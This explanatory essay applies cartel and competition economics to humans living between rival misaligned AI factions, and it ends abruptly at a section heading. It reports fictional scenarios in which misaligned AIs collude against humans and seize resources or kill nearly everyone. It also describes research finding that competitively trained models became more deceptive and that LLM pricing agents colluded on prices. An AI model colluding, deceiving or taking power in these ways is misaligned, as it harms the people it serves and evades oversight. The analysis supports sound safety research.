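# Cartel and Competition Analogies for Humans Caught Between Rival AI Systems

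## Rival AI systems and the people between them

Economists have studied in detail how outsiders fare when powerful parties compete and when they combine. Shoppers, for example, pay less when shops compete and more when shops agree on prices. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply similar reasoning to a situation that does not yet exist, in which several very capable AI systems, each with its own goals, share a world with humans who control none of them. The comparison could help those humans decide whether to encourage or fear rivalry among the systems. It could also mislead them badly, because markets depend on conditions that powerful AI systems might not respect.

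The simplest case has two AI factions, each an AI system or a group of systems with shared goals that bargains or fights as one party. Both are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from those of the humans they affect, though they need not be malicious. One might aim to run as much scientific computing as possible and the other to build as many factories as possible, both without regard for human welfare. Neither can defeat the other quickly. Tens of millions of third parties, people who belong to neither faction, live between them. They own farmland, do skilled work and operate power plants whose electricity both factions could use. Should they hope that the factions keep competing or make a deal?

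What a faction "wants" is shorthand here for the preferences shown by what it reliably does. Mohseni (2026) identifies the preferences of both humans and AI systems this way in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, without making any claim about inner states. This is enough to address the question about the two factions.

### Two opposed intuitions

One strategy for people caught between rival AI systems is to hope that the systems compete and, if possible, to encourage them to. The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes this strategy before arguing against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) The reasoning behind the strategy is that systems misaligned with humanity are probably misaligned with one another too, so humans might be able to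 set up incentives under which each system does best by betraying the others and cooperating with people.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*, which summarises a *PNAS Nexus* paper, describes a gentler version. The researchers propose an ecosystem of many AI systems, each partly aligned with different human values, that compete and cooperate and so check one another's extremes. In *Contemplating artificial intelligence*, the writer David Brin (2026) similarly hopes for AI types diverse enough to hold each other accountable and prevent monoliths. The King's College proposal is an easier case than the two factions above because its systems are partly aligned with human values, while neither faction cares about humans at all.

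Small countries have some experience of being caught between rivals. In a June 1976 address held by the National Archives of Singapore (1976), a Singaporean speaker granted that small nations get better bargains on weapons while the great powers are intense rivals, but added that the buyer still becomes a hostage of its main supplier.

One fear about relying on competition is that AI systems would deal with each other at human expense, since humans hold things the systems could divide. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that this is the likely outcome, using a story. Two industrial nations, old enemies, arrive in the land of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to show one nation where the resources are and to lead the other into a trap, in exchange for protection. The offer is valuable, but the two nations' envoys meet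 each other far more often than they meet the tribe, and one side can use the offer as a bargaining chip against the other. Word of the plot gets out, the threatened side makes a counteroffer that the tribe could never match, and the nations divide the land between them. The argument assumes only that the strong can negotiate with each other faster than the weak can negotiate with either, even if the strong have no loyalty to each other.

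A commenter objected that colonial history went differently. Rival colonizers mostly fought each other, tribes took sides, and the choice of ally seems to have mattered. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The essay's author asked how often the colonized came out ahead by playing both sides, and the commenter did not claim that they generally had. Neither counted cases, so the exchange leaves that question open. It does separate two claims that the hope for competition tends to conflate, that the strong will fail to combine and that the weak will gain if they don't combine.

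Two fictional forecasts include such deals between AI systems. In *AI 2027*, a scenario about an American and a Chinese AI project racing each other, the leading systems on the two sides are misaligned in different ways. They agree to support each other's interests against the humans, then propose a public treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. The successor inherits their distorted values, has no rival, and kills almost everyone in 2030. The story in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) ends less badly. Two misaligned systems ally, estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and open talks with a third system that is aligned with its American developers. They leave Earth alone and take three-fourths of the rest of the universe. Both stories are fiction and aren't evidence about real events, but the contrast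 fits the essay's argument about access to the negotiations, since a capable AI system represents the humans in the milder story and nobody does in the deadly one.

The opposite answer is to hope for a deal, perhaps almost any deal, because a war between AI systems could destroy what humans live on. In an East African proverb, when elephants fight, it is the grass that suffers. Jomo Kenyatta of Kenya and Norodom Sihanouk of Cambodia both applied it to their own countries during the Cold War (Popik, *When elephants fight, it is the grass that suffers*). The economist Danny Quah (2026) similarly argues that small states now have a stronger incentive than great powers to defend cooperation and preserve peace.

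*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, is the fullest statement of this worry for AI systems. It warns that failed bargaining between such systems could, at worst, end in human extinction. The article relies on the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came to the brink of total nuclear war even though both would have regarded it as a moral catastrophe.

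Greater intelligence might not have kept the two parties from war. Many ways of dividing a disputed territory can be better for both than fighting, but the parties may have different rules for deciding which division is fair. If one makes a final offer that the other has committed itself to refusing, they fight. They may also start with different beliefs about each other, so that one mistakes a real threat for a bluff. The article shows that clever agents can fail in these ways, but not how often they would.

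Other writers doubt particular deals. *AI 2027 Response* points out that a system's values may be fused with its whole architecture and hard to extract. The two systems in *AI 2027* might then rather fight than trust a joint successor to carry their values forward. The AI Futures Project story's author considers it plausible that the deal there would collapse into world war, and followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also raises the possibility that one of two misaligned systems would confront humans first, to get an advantage over the other. The paper leaves this as an unproven conjecture for future work.

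### Bidding and war

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "rivalry". From here on, it means a state in which factions act separately and each can gain at another's expense. Rivalry can be peaceful or violent. When two factions bid against each other for the electricity from a single power plant, the rivalry is peaceful and the plant's operators benefit. It is violent if one faction bombs the plant to keep the electricity from the other, which harms both the operators and the hospital that the plant supplies.

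Economists' findings about the benefits of competition concern bidding. They depend on a plant's owner being able to turn down an offer and still own the plant, which requires someone to enforce property rights.

The hospital's loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. Peaceful rivalry also produces externalities. For example, two factions racing to build factories can pollute a river.

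Deals between the factions can also both help and hurt people. A cartel is a group of rivals that agree, openly or tacitly, to act as one toward outsiders, which is called collusion. Power plant operators would be safer if the two factions agreed to stop bombing the plants, but poorer if the factions agreed never to outbid each other for electricity. One treaty could contain both clauses, and whether humans should welcome it would depend on how much each clause mattered to them.

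*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of collusion, which is secretive cooperation at another party's expense, explicit if the colluders communicate and tacit if they do not. Pricing algorithms already show signs of colluding, but they may not intend to, and existing law may not cover what they do. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion may not hold for systems that communicate in ways very different from ours. The paper's definition also covers systems that were never competitors. If two systems have compatible interests from the start and their cooperation is undesirable, they are colluding, and the paper calls them "jointly *misaligned*".

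The same work defines conflict separately, as any outcome among agents with partly clashing goals in which at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. If only the two factions count as agents, a treaty that divides all human farmland between them without waste involves no conflict. Under these definitions, the treaty is a failure only as collusion, and only because people outside it also have interests.

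### Customer, supplier, bystander, prey

How rivalry or a deal between AI factions affects people depends on what a faction wants from them and whether they can refuse.

| Position | What the faction wants from you | Can you refuse? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Payment or loyalty, in return for something it provides | Yes, by going without or going to a rival | A shopper in a town with two supermarkets |
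| Supplier | Something you own or do, in return for payment | Yes, by keeping it or selling to a rival | A dairy farmer within reach of two creameries |
| Bystander | Nothing | There is no offer to refuse | A family under the flight path of two competing airlines |
| Prey | Something you have, with or without payment | No, or only at a cost worse than giving it up | A shopkeeper who pays a gang for "protection" |

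One person can hold several of these positions at once. A plant operator in the territory between the factions might buy medicine from one, sell electricity to the other and breathe dust from both. If the faction buying the electricity then sends armed drones to the plant, the operator becomes prey. The faction wants the same electricity it was paying for the week before, and the only difference is that the operator can no longer refuse to supply it.

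People's positions can also change without any action on their part. If a faction builds its own reactors, an operator that had supplied its power becomes a bystander. Bystanders lose that position in turn when a faction finds a use for the land they occupy. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy builds around people for about three months before the AI behind it decides that they are in the way.

The ability to refuse is also a matter of degree. As a customer, the Singaporean speaker's small nation had a real choice before it bought its weapons system and much less of one afterwards.

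### What a voluntary deal guarantees

The freedom to refuse is only as valuable as what happens after a refusal. Bargaining theorists use the term "disagreement point" for what a party gets if bargaining fails. It is easy to confuse this with the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before advanced AI existed. Mohseni distinguishes the two and relates them by the formula d = (1 − δ)b, where d is the human disagreement point, b is the baseline, and δ is the fraction of the baseline that humans lose if talks with the AI break down.

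Suppose the people of the territory had a standard of living worth 100 before AI. If their talks with a faction fail, the faction takes much of their land and fuel or outbids them for it, and their standard of living falls by 40%. Then δ is 0.4 and their disagreement point is 60. Suppose also that the faction would have 200 without a deal, and that a deal would raise the combined total to 300 because willing operators run power plants better than anyone else can. The two parties then gain 300 − 60 − 200 = 40 by agreeing. If they split that gain evenly, humans end up with 80 and the faction with 220. Both sides sign freely, without fighting, and do better than they would have without the deal, but humans are still 20 worse off than before AI.

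The even split may be optimistic. If a faction can hold out for nine-tenths of the gain, humans are left with 64. Even if humans captured the whole gain, they would only return to 100 in this example.

The threat of war can reduce what humans receive even if no war occurs. Suppose a breakdown of talks would now lead to a war across the territory in which humans would lose 70%, and the other figures stay the same. The human disagreement point drops to 30, the gain from agreeing rises to 70, and an even split gives humans 65 instead of 80. Rivalry between factions may therefore increase humans' share of the gain, through bidding, while lowering their disagreement point, through the prospect of war. Both could happen to the same people in the same year.

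Mohseni uses the pre-AI baseline to test the hope that humans and AI will both benefit from their relationship, because those who hold that hope set this standard. Mohseni does not claim that it is the right standard of fairness, and also concedes an exception. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything humans have, δ is zero, humans keep their 100 when talks fail, and they have no reason to accept a worse deal. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the factions have a use for what humans hold. Mohseni expects that they would if their goals are open-ended, since such goals can absorb any amount of land, energy and material, and being outbid for these things hurts people even in peacetime. A faction with a rival has a further motive to take what humans hold, because the rival may take whatever it leaves.

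## Humans as customers of competing AI systems

A customer is someone who has something a seller wants, can take it to another seller, and can judge what they get in return. A shopper in a town with two supermarkets meets all three conditions. Someone with only one pharmacy within reach fails the second, because they can't take their money elsewhere. A patient who can't tell a useful drug from a useless one fails the third, and may change pharmacies every month without gaining anything.

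Buyers of AI services can switch providers, but most don't. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of business teams changed their model provider within a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing provider. Yet between 2023 and 2025 Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% to 40%, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. The paper attributes this to businesses adding a second provider and rarely replacing the first. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, likewise found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to language models, commonly use several models at once. Buyers with two providers can shift spending between them without dropping either.

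### One market, three outcomes

Suppose the two AI factions sell the same medicine to the people living between them. At a price of P, people buy 100 − P doses, and each dose costs a faction 20 to make. Buyers' surplus is the most that buyers would pay for their doses minus what they pay.

If the factions form a cartel, they set the price at 60, which maximizes their joint profit, (P − 20)(100 − P). People buy 40 doses. The keenest buyer would have paid almost 100 and so gains almost 40, while the last buyer gains nothing, so the buyers' total surplus is ½ × 40 × 40 = 800.

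In economist Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, each faction separately decides how many doses to make. If one makes q doses, the other earns the most by making (80 − q)/2. Both do this only when each makes 26.7 doses, and the price is then 46.7. In Joseph Bertrand's model, the factions set prices instead. At any price above 20, either faction can take the whole market by charging slightly less, so the price falls to 20.

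| How the factions behave | Price | Doses sold | Buyers' surplus | Factions' joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Choose quantities (Cournot) | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 |
| Undercut on price (Bertrand) | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 |

A second seller can therefore quadruple buyers' gains or slightly less than double them. Buyers gain the most when sellers can expand output quickly and their products are interchangeable. Language models don't seem to be interchangeable. Fradkin concludes from the OpenRouter data that they differ enough for providers to keep some power over prices.

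Even the surplus of 3,200 is a gain over going without the medicine, not over the pre-AI baseline.

### What a faction could want from human customers

Competition helps buyers only while sellers want their business. Shops want money because they can spend it. An AI faction would want human money for the same reason, as long as people owned things it had yet to acquire, such as power plants and land. Once it could make or take everything it used, human money would no longer buy it anything it needed.

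Data might lose its value sooner. A faction needs only one copy of an archive of medical records, so the people who hand it over have nothing left to bargain with. Fresh information about what people want keeps its value longer, though mainly to a faction that still sells to people. Data center owners keep leverage over a faction if they rent to it, because they can stop renting, but they lose that leverage if they sell the data center for a single payment.

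Legal permission and political support are valuable while human governments can enforce their decisions. A faction may need a permit for a reactor, or a parliamentary majority in an upcoming vote on who may use the national grid. Rivalry could keep this support valuable even after neither faction needs it for itself, since each might bargain for it just to keep it from the other. Nobody knows how long any of these things would last, but people would probably keep their position longest by supplying what a faction needs repeatedly.

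### Competing advisers

Much of what AI systems sell is advice, and buyers find advice harder to judge than a price. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first circulated in 2025, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition could make misaligned advisers give good advice anyway. In their model, a human user, Alice, must choose an action without knowing some relevant fact, such as which disease a patient has. Several AIs know more than she does. Each has its own preferences about which action she takes, and gets nothing merely from being consulted. The AIs commit to fixed ways of conversing, Alice learns how each behaves, and she then consults them and chooses the action that suits her best.

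The result depends on what the paper calls the convex hull condition. Some weighted average of the AIs' goals must come close to Alice's own goals, even if no single AI's goals do. In symbols, for every action a and every state of the world y,

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is the outcome's value to Alice, and U₁ to Uₖ are its values to each of the k AIs. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest remaining error.

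The paper's example is a doctor who takes advice from AIs sponsored by drug makers. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the patients need drug A, half need drug B, and the doctor can't tell which. The right drug gives a patient 10 points of health and the wrong one gives 4. Each AI scores health as the doctor does, but adds 8 points whenever she prescribes its sponsor's drug. If maker A's AI is the only one, it recommends drug A for everyone, because even for a patient who needs B, drug A scores 4 + 8 = 12 and drug B scores 10. The doctor's patients then average 7 points, the same as if she had chosen between the drugs at random.

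When maker B's AI arrives, one of the two AIs collects the 8 points whichever drug the doctor prescribes, so the average of their goals is health plus 4. Subtracting the constant 4 leaves the doctor's own goal, so ε is zero.

Suppose both AIs push their own brand and the doctor uses A's. B's AI then gets only 7 points per patient. It can do better by being slightly more honest than its rival, recommending A to a few of the patients who need it. The doctor switches to B's AI, which collects its bonus on nearly everyone else and averages almost 15 points. A's AI can then do the same. They undercut each other on bias as Bertrand's sellers do on price, and have no reason to stop until the advice is fully honest and patients average 10.

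The general proof starts by supposing that Alice is getting poor advice at a Nash equilibrium, where no AI could gain by changing its behavior alone. Any of the AIs could win her over by switching to the most helpful behavior possible, but none would gain from doing so. The resulting outcome would therefore score no higher on the weighted average of their goals. That average matches Alice's own goal to within ε, so the switch would improve her outcome by at most 2ε.

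Collina and colleagues prove this for three kinds of user:

- A user who consults every AI before acting comes within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned AI would give her, provided such an AI could teach her the best action.
- A user who tests the AIs and then deals only with the best one gets the same guarantee without that proviso.
- A user who reports her beliefs honestly, and picks better actions more often but not always, also does nearly as well as if she knew everything the AIs know. This requires that her information and theirs partly substitute for each other. Her guarantee is looser because it also subtracts an allowance for imperfect conversation and another for her imperfect choices.

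Having several advisers isn't enough if they ignore one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defense attorney, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. A correct verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one is worth 1. The judge's goals are exactly the sum of the two lawyers' goals, so the condition holds. If each lawyer plans as though the judge will hear nobody else, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defense attorney describes half of the guilty as innocent, the largest share at which the judge will still acquit everyone described that way. The judge averages 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without listening. If the lawyers took account of each other, they would have to reveal the truth, and the judge would average 2.

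The convex hull condition looks hard for the two factions to meet. The doctor's AIs both value health, but a faction that cares only about computing and one that cares only about factories place no value on hospitals, so no weighted average of their goals will either. Honest advice about hospitals would have to come through ordinary trade, from a faction that wanted the hospital's payments enough to compete for them.

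### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of imperfect AIs can match a target better than the best single AI. In one test, the target was the scores that the language model GPT-4.1-mini gave to 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset when instructed to answer as an everyday person. They then had another model reword that instruction in 100 ways, creating 100 AIs that were each slightly off target. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. In a similar test, the target was the average human rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the error fell by about 75%.

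The weights mattered a great deal. A plain average of the 100 film-rating AIs did worse than the best one alone, so averaging wasn't enough to cancel out their errors. The best combination for films used only about 26 of the 100.

The researchers tested individual people's opinions using OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from people and nine language models. They sampled 50 respondents from each survey panel. A weighted combination of models consistently matched a respondent better than the best single model, and the match generally improved with more models. However, the models weren't competing for anyone, so the experiment tests only whether a suitable mix exists. It also measures average error, while the theorems require a small error for every action and state.

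The paper's simulations do include competition. Small tables listed what each action was worth to Alice and to each of five or six AIs. Each AI started with the advice that suited it best, then in turn could change its advice if the change would win Alice over and benefit the AI. The researchers also searched for the stable outcome that was worst for Alice. Even in that outcome, she never did worse than the theory guaranteed, and in most cases going from one AI to two helped her significantly. The simulated AIs were built to follow the model's rules, so the results check the mathematics but are little evidence of how real systems would behave.

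### Fixed behavior and informed users

Alice can rely on her tests because the theory assumes that the AIs can't change afterwards. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption for current technology, since developers train a model's weights at great expense and then leave them fixed. They concede that it will fit less well as AI agents carry more memory between sessions, and that the theory may then need models of "cheap talk", in which nothing binds a speaker in advance. A faction that could tell a trial period from real use might be honest only during the trial.

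They also assume that Alice draws correct conclusions from what she hears, and they call their analysis highly stylized. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied audiences that can't check what they are told. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each message without seeing the facts behind them, and the researchers then trained the models on the winning versions.

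Deceptive or harmful content rose in nine out of ten cases. After one form of this training, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's about 56% of the time, while the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's posts but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in Llama's, so winning an audience doesn't always require more deception. Most messages stayed accurate, but real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the market would have rewarded the change.

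Rinehart (2026), in *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, argues the opposite, that competition has given AI companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, such as Petri, an AI agent that probes other models for deception, sycophancy and sabotage. This argument and El and Zou's could both be right, since competition may reward honesty when somebody can measure it and persuasion otherwise. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) makes a similar point formally. It splits a user's benefit from access to more platforms into the value of wider choice and the distortion from platforms' strategic reports about what they offer. Without some assessment of the platforms' credibility, the distortion can cancel that value.

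### Users whose choices count

In the doctor's case, the AIs can affect patients only through what she prescribes. If maker A's AI could fill prescriptions itself, it would gain nothing by winning her over with honest advice. A faction that no longer needed what humans offer would likewise gain nothing by winning them over that way.

Alice is also one user with one set of goals, while the people between two factions disagree with one another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the analysis to many users and find that much depends on whether an AI provider can treat them differently. In a simplified version of their counterexample, provider 1 scores 1/3 if Ann learns the truth and acts on it, and 2/3 if Ben stays ignorant and does nothing. Provider 2 has the same preferences with Ann and Ben swapped. If each provider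 must give everyone the same answers, it scores 2/3 by staying silent and only 1/3 by disclosing the truth, so both stay silent and neither user learns anything. If they can answer users separately, provider 1 informs Ann and provider 2 informs Ben.

When each user is treated separately, a version of the convex hull condition protects every user, and a newcomer with unusual preferences can't remove the guarantee for existing users, as one could under a single public policy. Some users may still fare worse than others. When the follow-up compared demographic groups in OpinionQA with mixes of language models, the hardest groups to match had errors 5% to 20% above the average. Among political groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match.

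### Pacts between advisers

In a Nash equilibrium, no AI can gain by changing its strategy alone, but several may still gain by changing theirs together. When the convex hull condition holds exactly, however, honest advice already maximizes a weighted average of the AIs' goals, so no pact can make every AI with a positive weight better off unless one of them pays another.

Payments between the two sides can break this protection. Suppose maker A's AI counts 20 extra points for each sale of drug A, while B's counts only 2 for each sale of drug B. The condition still holds, with a weight of 1/11 on A's AI and 10/11 on B's. Under honest advice, A's AI averages 20 points per patient and B's averages 11. If both recommend drug A to everybody, they average 27 and 7. If A's side then pays B's side the equivalent of 5 points per patient, they end up with 22 and 12, so both do better than under honest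 advice, while the average for the doctor's patients drops from 10 points to 7. Whether AI systems would form and keep such pacts is a question about cartels.

### Errors that point the same way

A bias that all the AIs share is harder to remove, because they don't need to make an agreement to maintain it. Suppose that both AIs now count 4 extra points whenever the doctor prescribes either patented drug instead of an old generic one. Half of the patients get 10 points of health from a patented drug and 6 from the generic, and the other half get 8 from a patented drug and 10 from the generic. Without advice, the doctor prescribes patented drugs to everyone, and patients average 9 points instead of the possible 10. Each AI gets an average of 13 points per patient if she stays uninformed and 12 if she learns which drug is better for each patient. Neither AI gains by telling her, and adding a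 hundred more AIs with the same bias wouldn't change that.

Collina and colleagues have a partial answer. If developers aim at the user's true goals and miss in independent, random directions, the average of many AIs will land close to the target. Their formula for how many AIs are enough is

k > [ln(2|A||Y|) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

where |A| and |Y| are the numbers of actions and states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. With ten treatments, ten conditions, an error of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and a 5% chance of failure, 415 AIs would be enough. Fewer might do, especially with well-chosen weights. But markets usually have a handful of leading sellers, and the errors of real models aren't independent.

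*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Better AI systems might therefore give users less of the diversity that the theory relies on.

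Rival AI systems that make the same mistakes can limit a customer's options as much as systems that share a goal. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found a shared bias against older applicants. Across ten model families, post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model's behavior, made the models agree more and was associated with fewer callbacks for these applicants. An older applicant rejected by one firm's model may therefore be rejected by the next firm's model too.

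### Competition for attention

Many online platforms are free to use and earn their money by selling users' attention to advertisers, so the user is more like the product than the customer. A faction that wanted people's data or political support could similarly compete for hours of conversation with them, whether or not the conversation did them any good.

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models competition between platforms that each choose how addictive to make their service. A more addictive service is worse to join, but once a person has joined, each additional minute on it is more rewarding. Platforms earn more the more time people spend on them.

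A person has 120 free minutes, and the benefit of each service depends on the minutes spent there minus its level of addictiveness, one of the forms the model allows. A lone platform gets all 120 minutes anyway, so it has no reason to make itself addictive. With two equally harmless platforms, each gets 60. If one raises its addictiveness to 20, the person spends 70 minutes there and 50 on the other. Once the other does the same, each is back to 60 minutes, but competition has made both services worse, because 60 minutes on either now gives only the benefit that 40 minutes gave before.

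The result reverses when attention is plentiful. A lone platform then makes its service addictive to draw more hours. Competition restrains this because people can drop one service and keep the others. This may help explain a disagreement among legal scholars over dark patterns, designs that manipulate users. *Mapping the Scholarship of Dark Pattern Regulation* (2024) reports that some blame a lack of competition, while others blame competition itself, arguing that a firm that declines to exploit its users' biases will lose to one that does.

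Charging users can restore some ordinary market discipline. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, platforms that earn only from a fixed price set addictiveness to zero. Users aren't always better off paying, however. When the services they could fall back on are addictive, users lose little by giving up any one of them, so each platform may have to offer more to be worth joining, sometimes more than it would if it charged a price. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) also finds an ambiguous effect in a different model, where greater reliance on advertising can lower the quality of content while giving more of it to people who would have paid little.

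## How cartels hold together and whether AI systems form them

Every member of a cartel has a reason to break it. If the two factions that sell medicine agree to charge 60 a dose, each earns 800 a month, half of their joint profit. Either could earn almost the full 1,600 by charging 59.99, because every buyer would switch to it. The agreement lasts only if a member that cheats eventually loses more than it gained by cheating.

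### When a price war is enough of a threat

Suppose each faction charges 60 as long as the other does, but if either cheats, both charge 20 from then on, which is what a dose costs to make. A faction that cheats earns nearly 1,600 in one month and nothing after that, while a faction that keeps to the agreement earns 800 every month.

The better choice depends on the faction's patience, δ, which is the value today of one unit of profit next month. At δ = 0.9, a faction treats 100 next month as worth 90 now. When n equal sellers share a joint profit of Π, loyalty is worth

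Π/n + δΠ/n + δ²Π/n + … = Π / [n(1 − δ)]

Cheating is worth almost Π. Loyalty is at least as good when n(1 − δ) ≤ 1, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To collude, two sellers need a patience of at least 0.5, four need at least 0.75 and ten need at least 0.9. Collusion gets harder with more sellers because each loyal member gets a smaller share, while a cheater can still take the whole market.

*Repeated play and collusion in an N-firm Bertrand oligopoly* (2015) points out that collusion also gets harder when the market might end. Suppose a faction values a dollar of profit next month at 90 cents today, but sees only an 80% chance that it will still be selling to people by then. That dollar is now worth 72 cents to it, which is enough to sustain a cartel of two such factions but not four. A faction that expects to stop needing human customers soon has little to fear from a price war, so its cartel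 might collapse shortly before it leaves the market.

### What helps a cartel and what breaks it

Cheating pays more when rivals are slow to notice it. If they take T months to react, the cheater takes the whole market for those months, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)^(1/T). With a three-month delay, two sellers need a patience of 0.79 instead of 0.5. Visible prices and quick retaliation therefore help cartels, while secret deals hurt them. For example, a faction could keep its list price at 60 and quietly sell to one hospital chain at 45.

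AI systems could react very quickly, which can make a cartel easier to sustain. If sellers value next year's profit at 0.9 of this year's and can change prices only once a year, at most ten of them can sustain a cartel. If they can change prices every month, they value next month's profit at about 0.991 of this month's, and the same calculation gives a limit of 114 sellers.

Cartels are also harder to sustain when their members are unequal. A member with a share s of the joint profit stays loyal only if s ≥ 1 − δ. At a patience (δ) of 0.8, a faction with 10% of the market would rather cheat. Members can sometimes solve this by dividing the profit differently. If one faction has a patience of 0.9 and the other only 0.3, an equal split fails because the impatient faction needs at least 70%. Giving the patient faction 25% and the impatient one 75% satisfies both.

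When a newcomer enters the market, a cartel's members can let it undercut them, fight it, or admit it and take smaller shares. Admitting a third equal member to a cartel of two raises the minimum patience (discount factor) each member needs to keep to the agreement from 0.5 to 0.67.

Real cartels often manage these problems. Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) reviewed a wide range of studies and found that many cartels survive, with an average duration of about five years. Cheating broke up some of them, but the entry of new firms and changing economic conditions were bigger challenges. Their later paper, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. This suggests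 that real cartels depend heavily on negotiation, though it doesn't refute the theory, in which a threat that works never has to be carried out.

Communication can help a cartel hold together even when nobody can check what its members say. Spector (2020), in *Cheap talk, monitoring and collusion*, shows how firms that report their own sales to each other can shift market share after an unexpected swing to avoid some price wars. AI factions that could exchange such reports constantly would have an advantage over the human managers in these studies.

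### AI sellers in simulated markets

The condition on δ shows when collusion is possible, but even very patient sellers might compete. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of simulated shops to see whether the models collude.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three to eight AI agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still colluded by using a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

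Visible prices seem to matter in other experiments as well. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied markets in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price every period after seeing the full history of rivals' prices could keep prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally revised the range of prices they drew from, moved toward the competitive price. The same kind of model can therefore collude or compete depending on how its owner uses it. But the agents differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't show whether seeing rivals' prices or some other difference mattered most.

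Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether different companies' models collude with each other. Each market had four sellers, run by Claude, Gemini, GPT or DeepSeek models. The sellers couldn't communicate, but saw everyone's prices for the previous 20 periods. Lee tested 11 combinations: four of the same kind, two each of every possible pair, and one of each. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the price that maximized joint profit was 2.05.

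| Sellers in the market | Share of a perfect cartel's extra profit | Average price | Buyers' surplus (0 = cartel, 1 = competition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 0.94 |

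The GPT sellers' prices drifted so far above 2.05 that the sellers captured none of the cartel's extra profit and their customers lost too. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets also got stuck at 3.00, the price every Gemini seller had happened to choose at the start. Buyers can therefore do worse with sellers that coordinate badly than with an efficient cartel.

Mixing models didn't reliably protect buyers. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices, because Gemini opened high and then stopped cutting. Yet Gemini earned the least of the three models that colluded. In markets with DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged an average of 1.85 and DeepSeek charged 1.79. That six-cent difference moved about a quarter of a cartel's extra profit to the DeepSeek sellers.

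Fear of price wars explains some of this behavior, but perhaps not all of it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses earlier experiments in which prices rose significantly after researchers inserted concerns about price wars into an agent's reasoning. But sellers in Lee's markets often did not retaliate against price cuts. After the first 30 periods, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the period after a fresh undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. A seller that cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the other three kept theirs unchanged would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices may have stayed high largely because no seller tried hard enough to profit by undercutting the others. More capable systems might find this opportunity, or they might learn to punish any seller that took it.

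### Differences that weaken collusion

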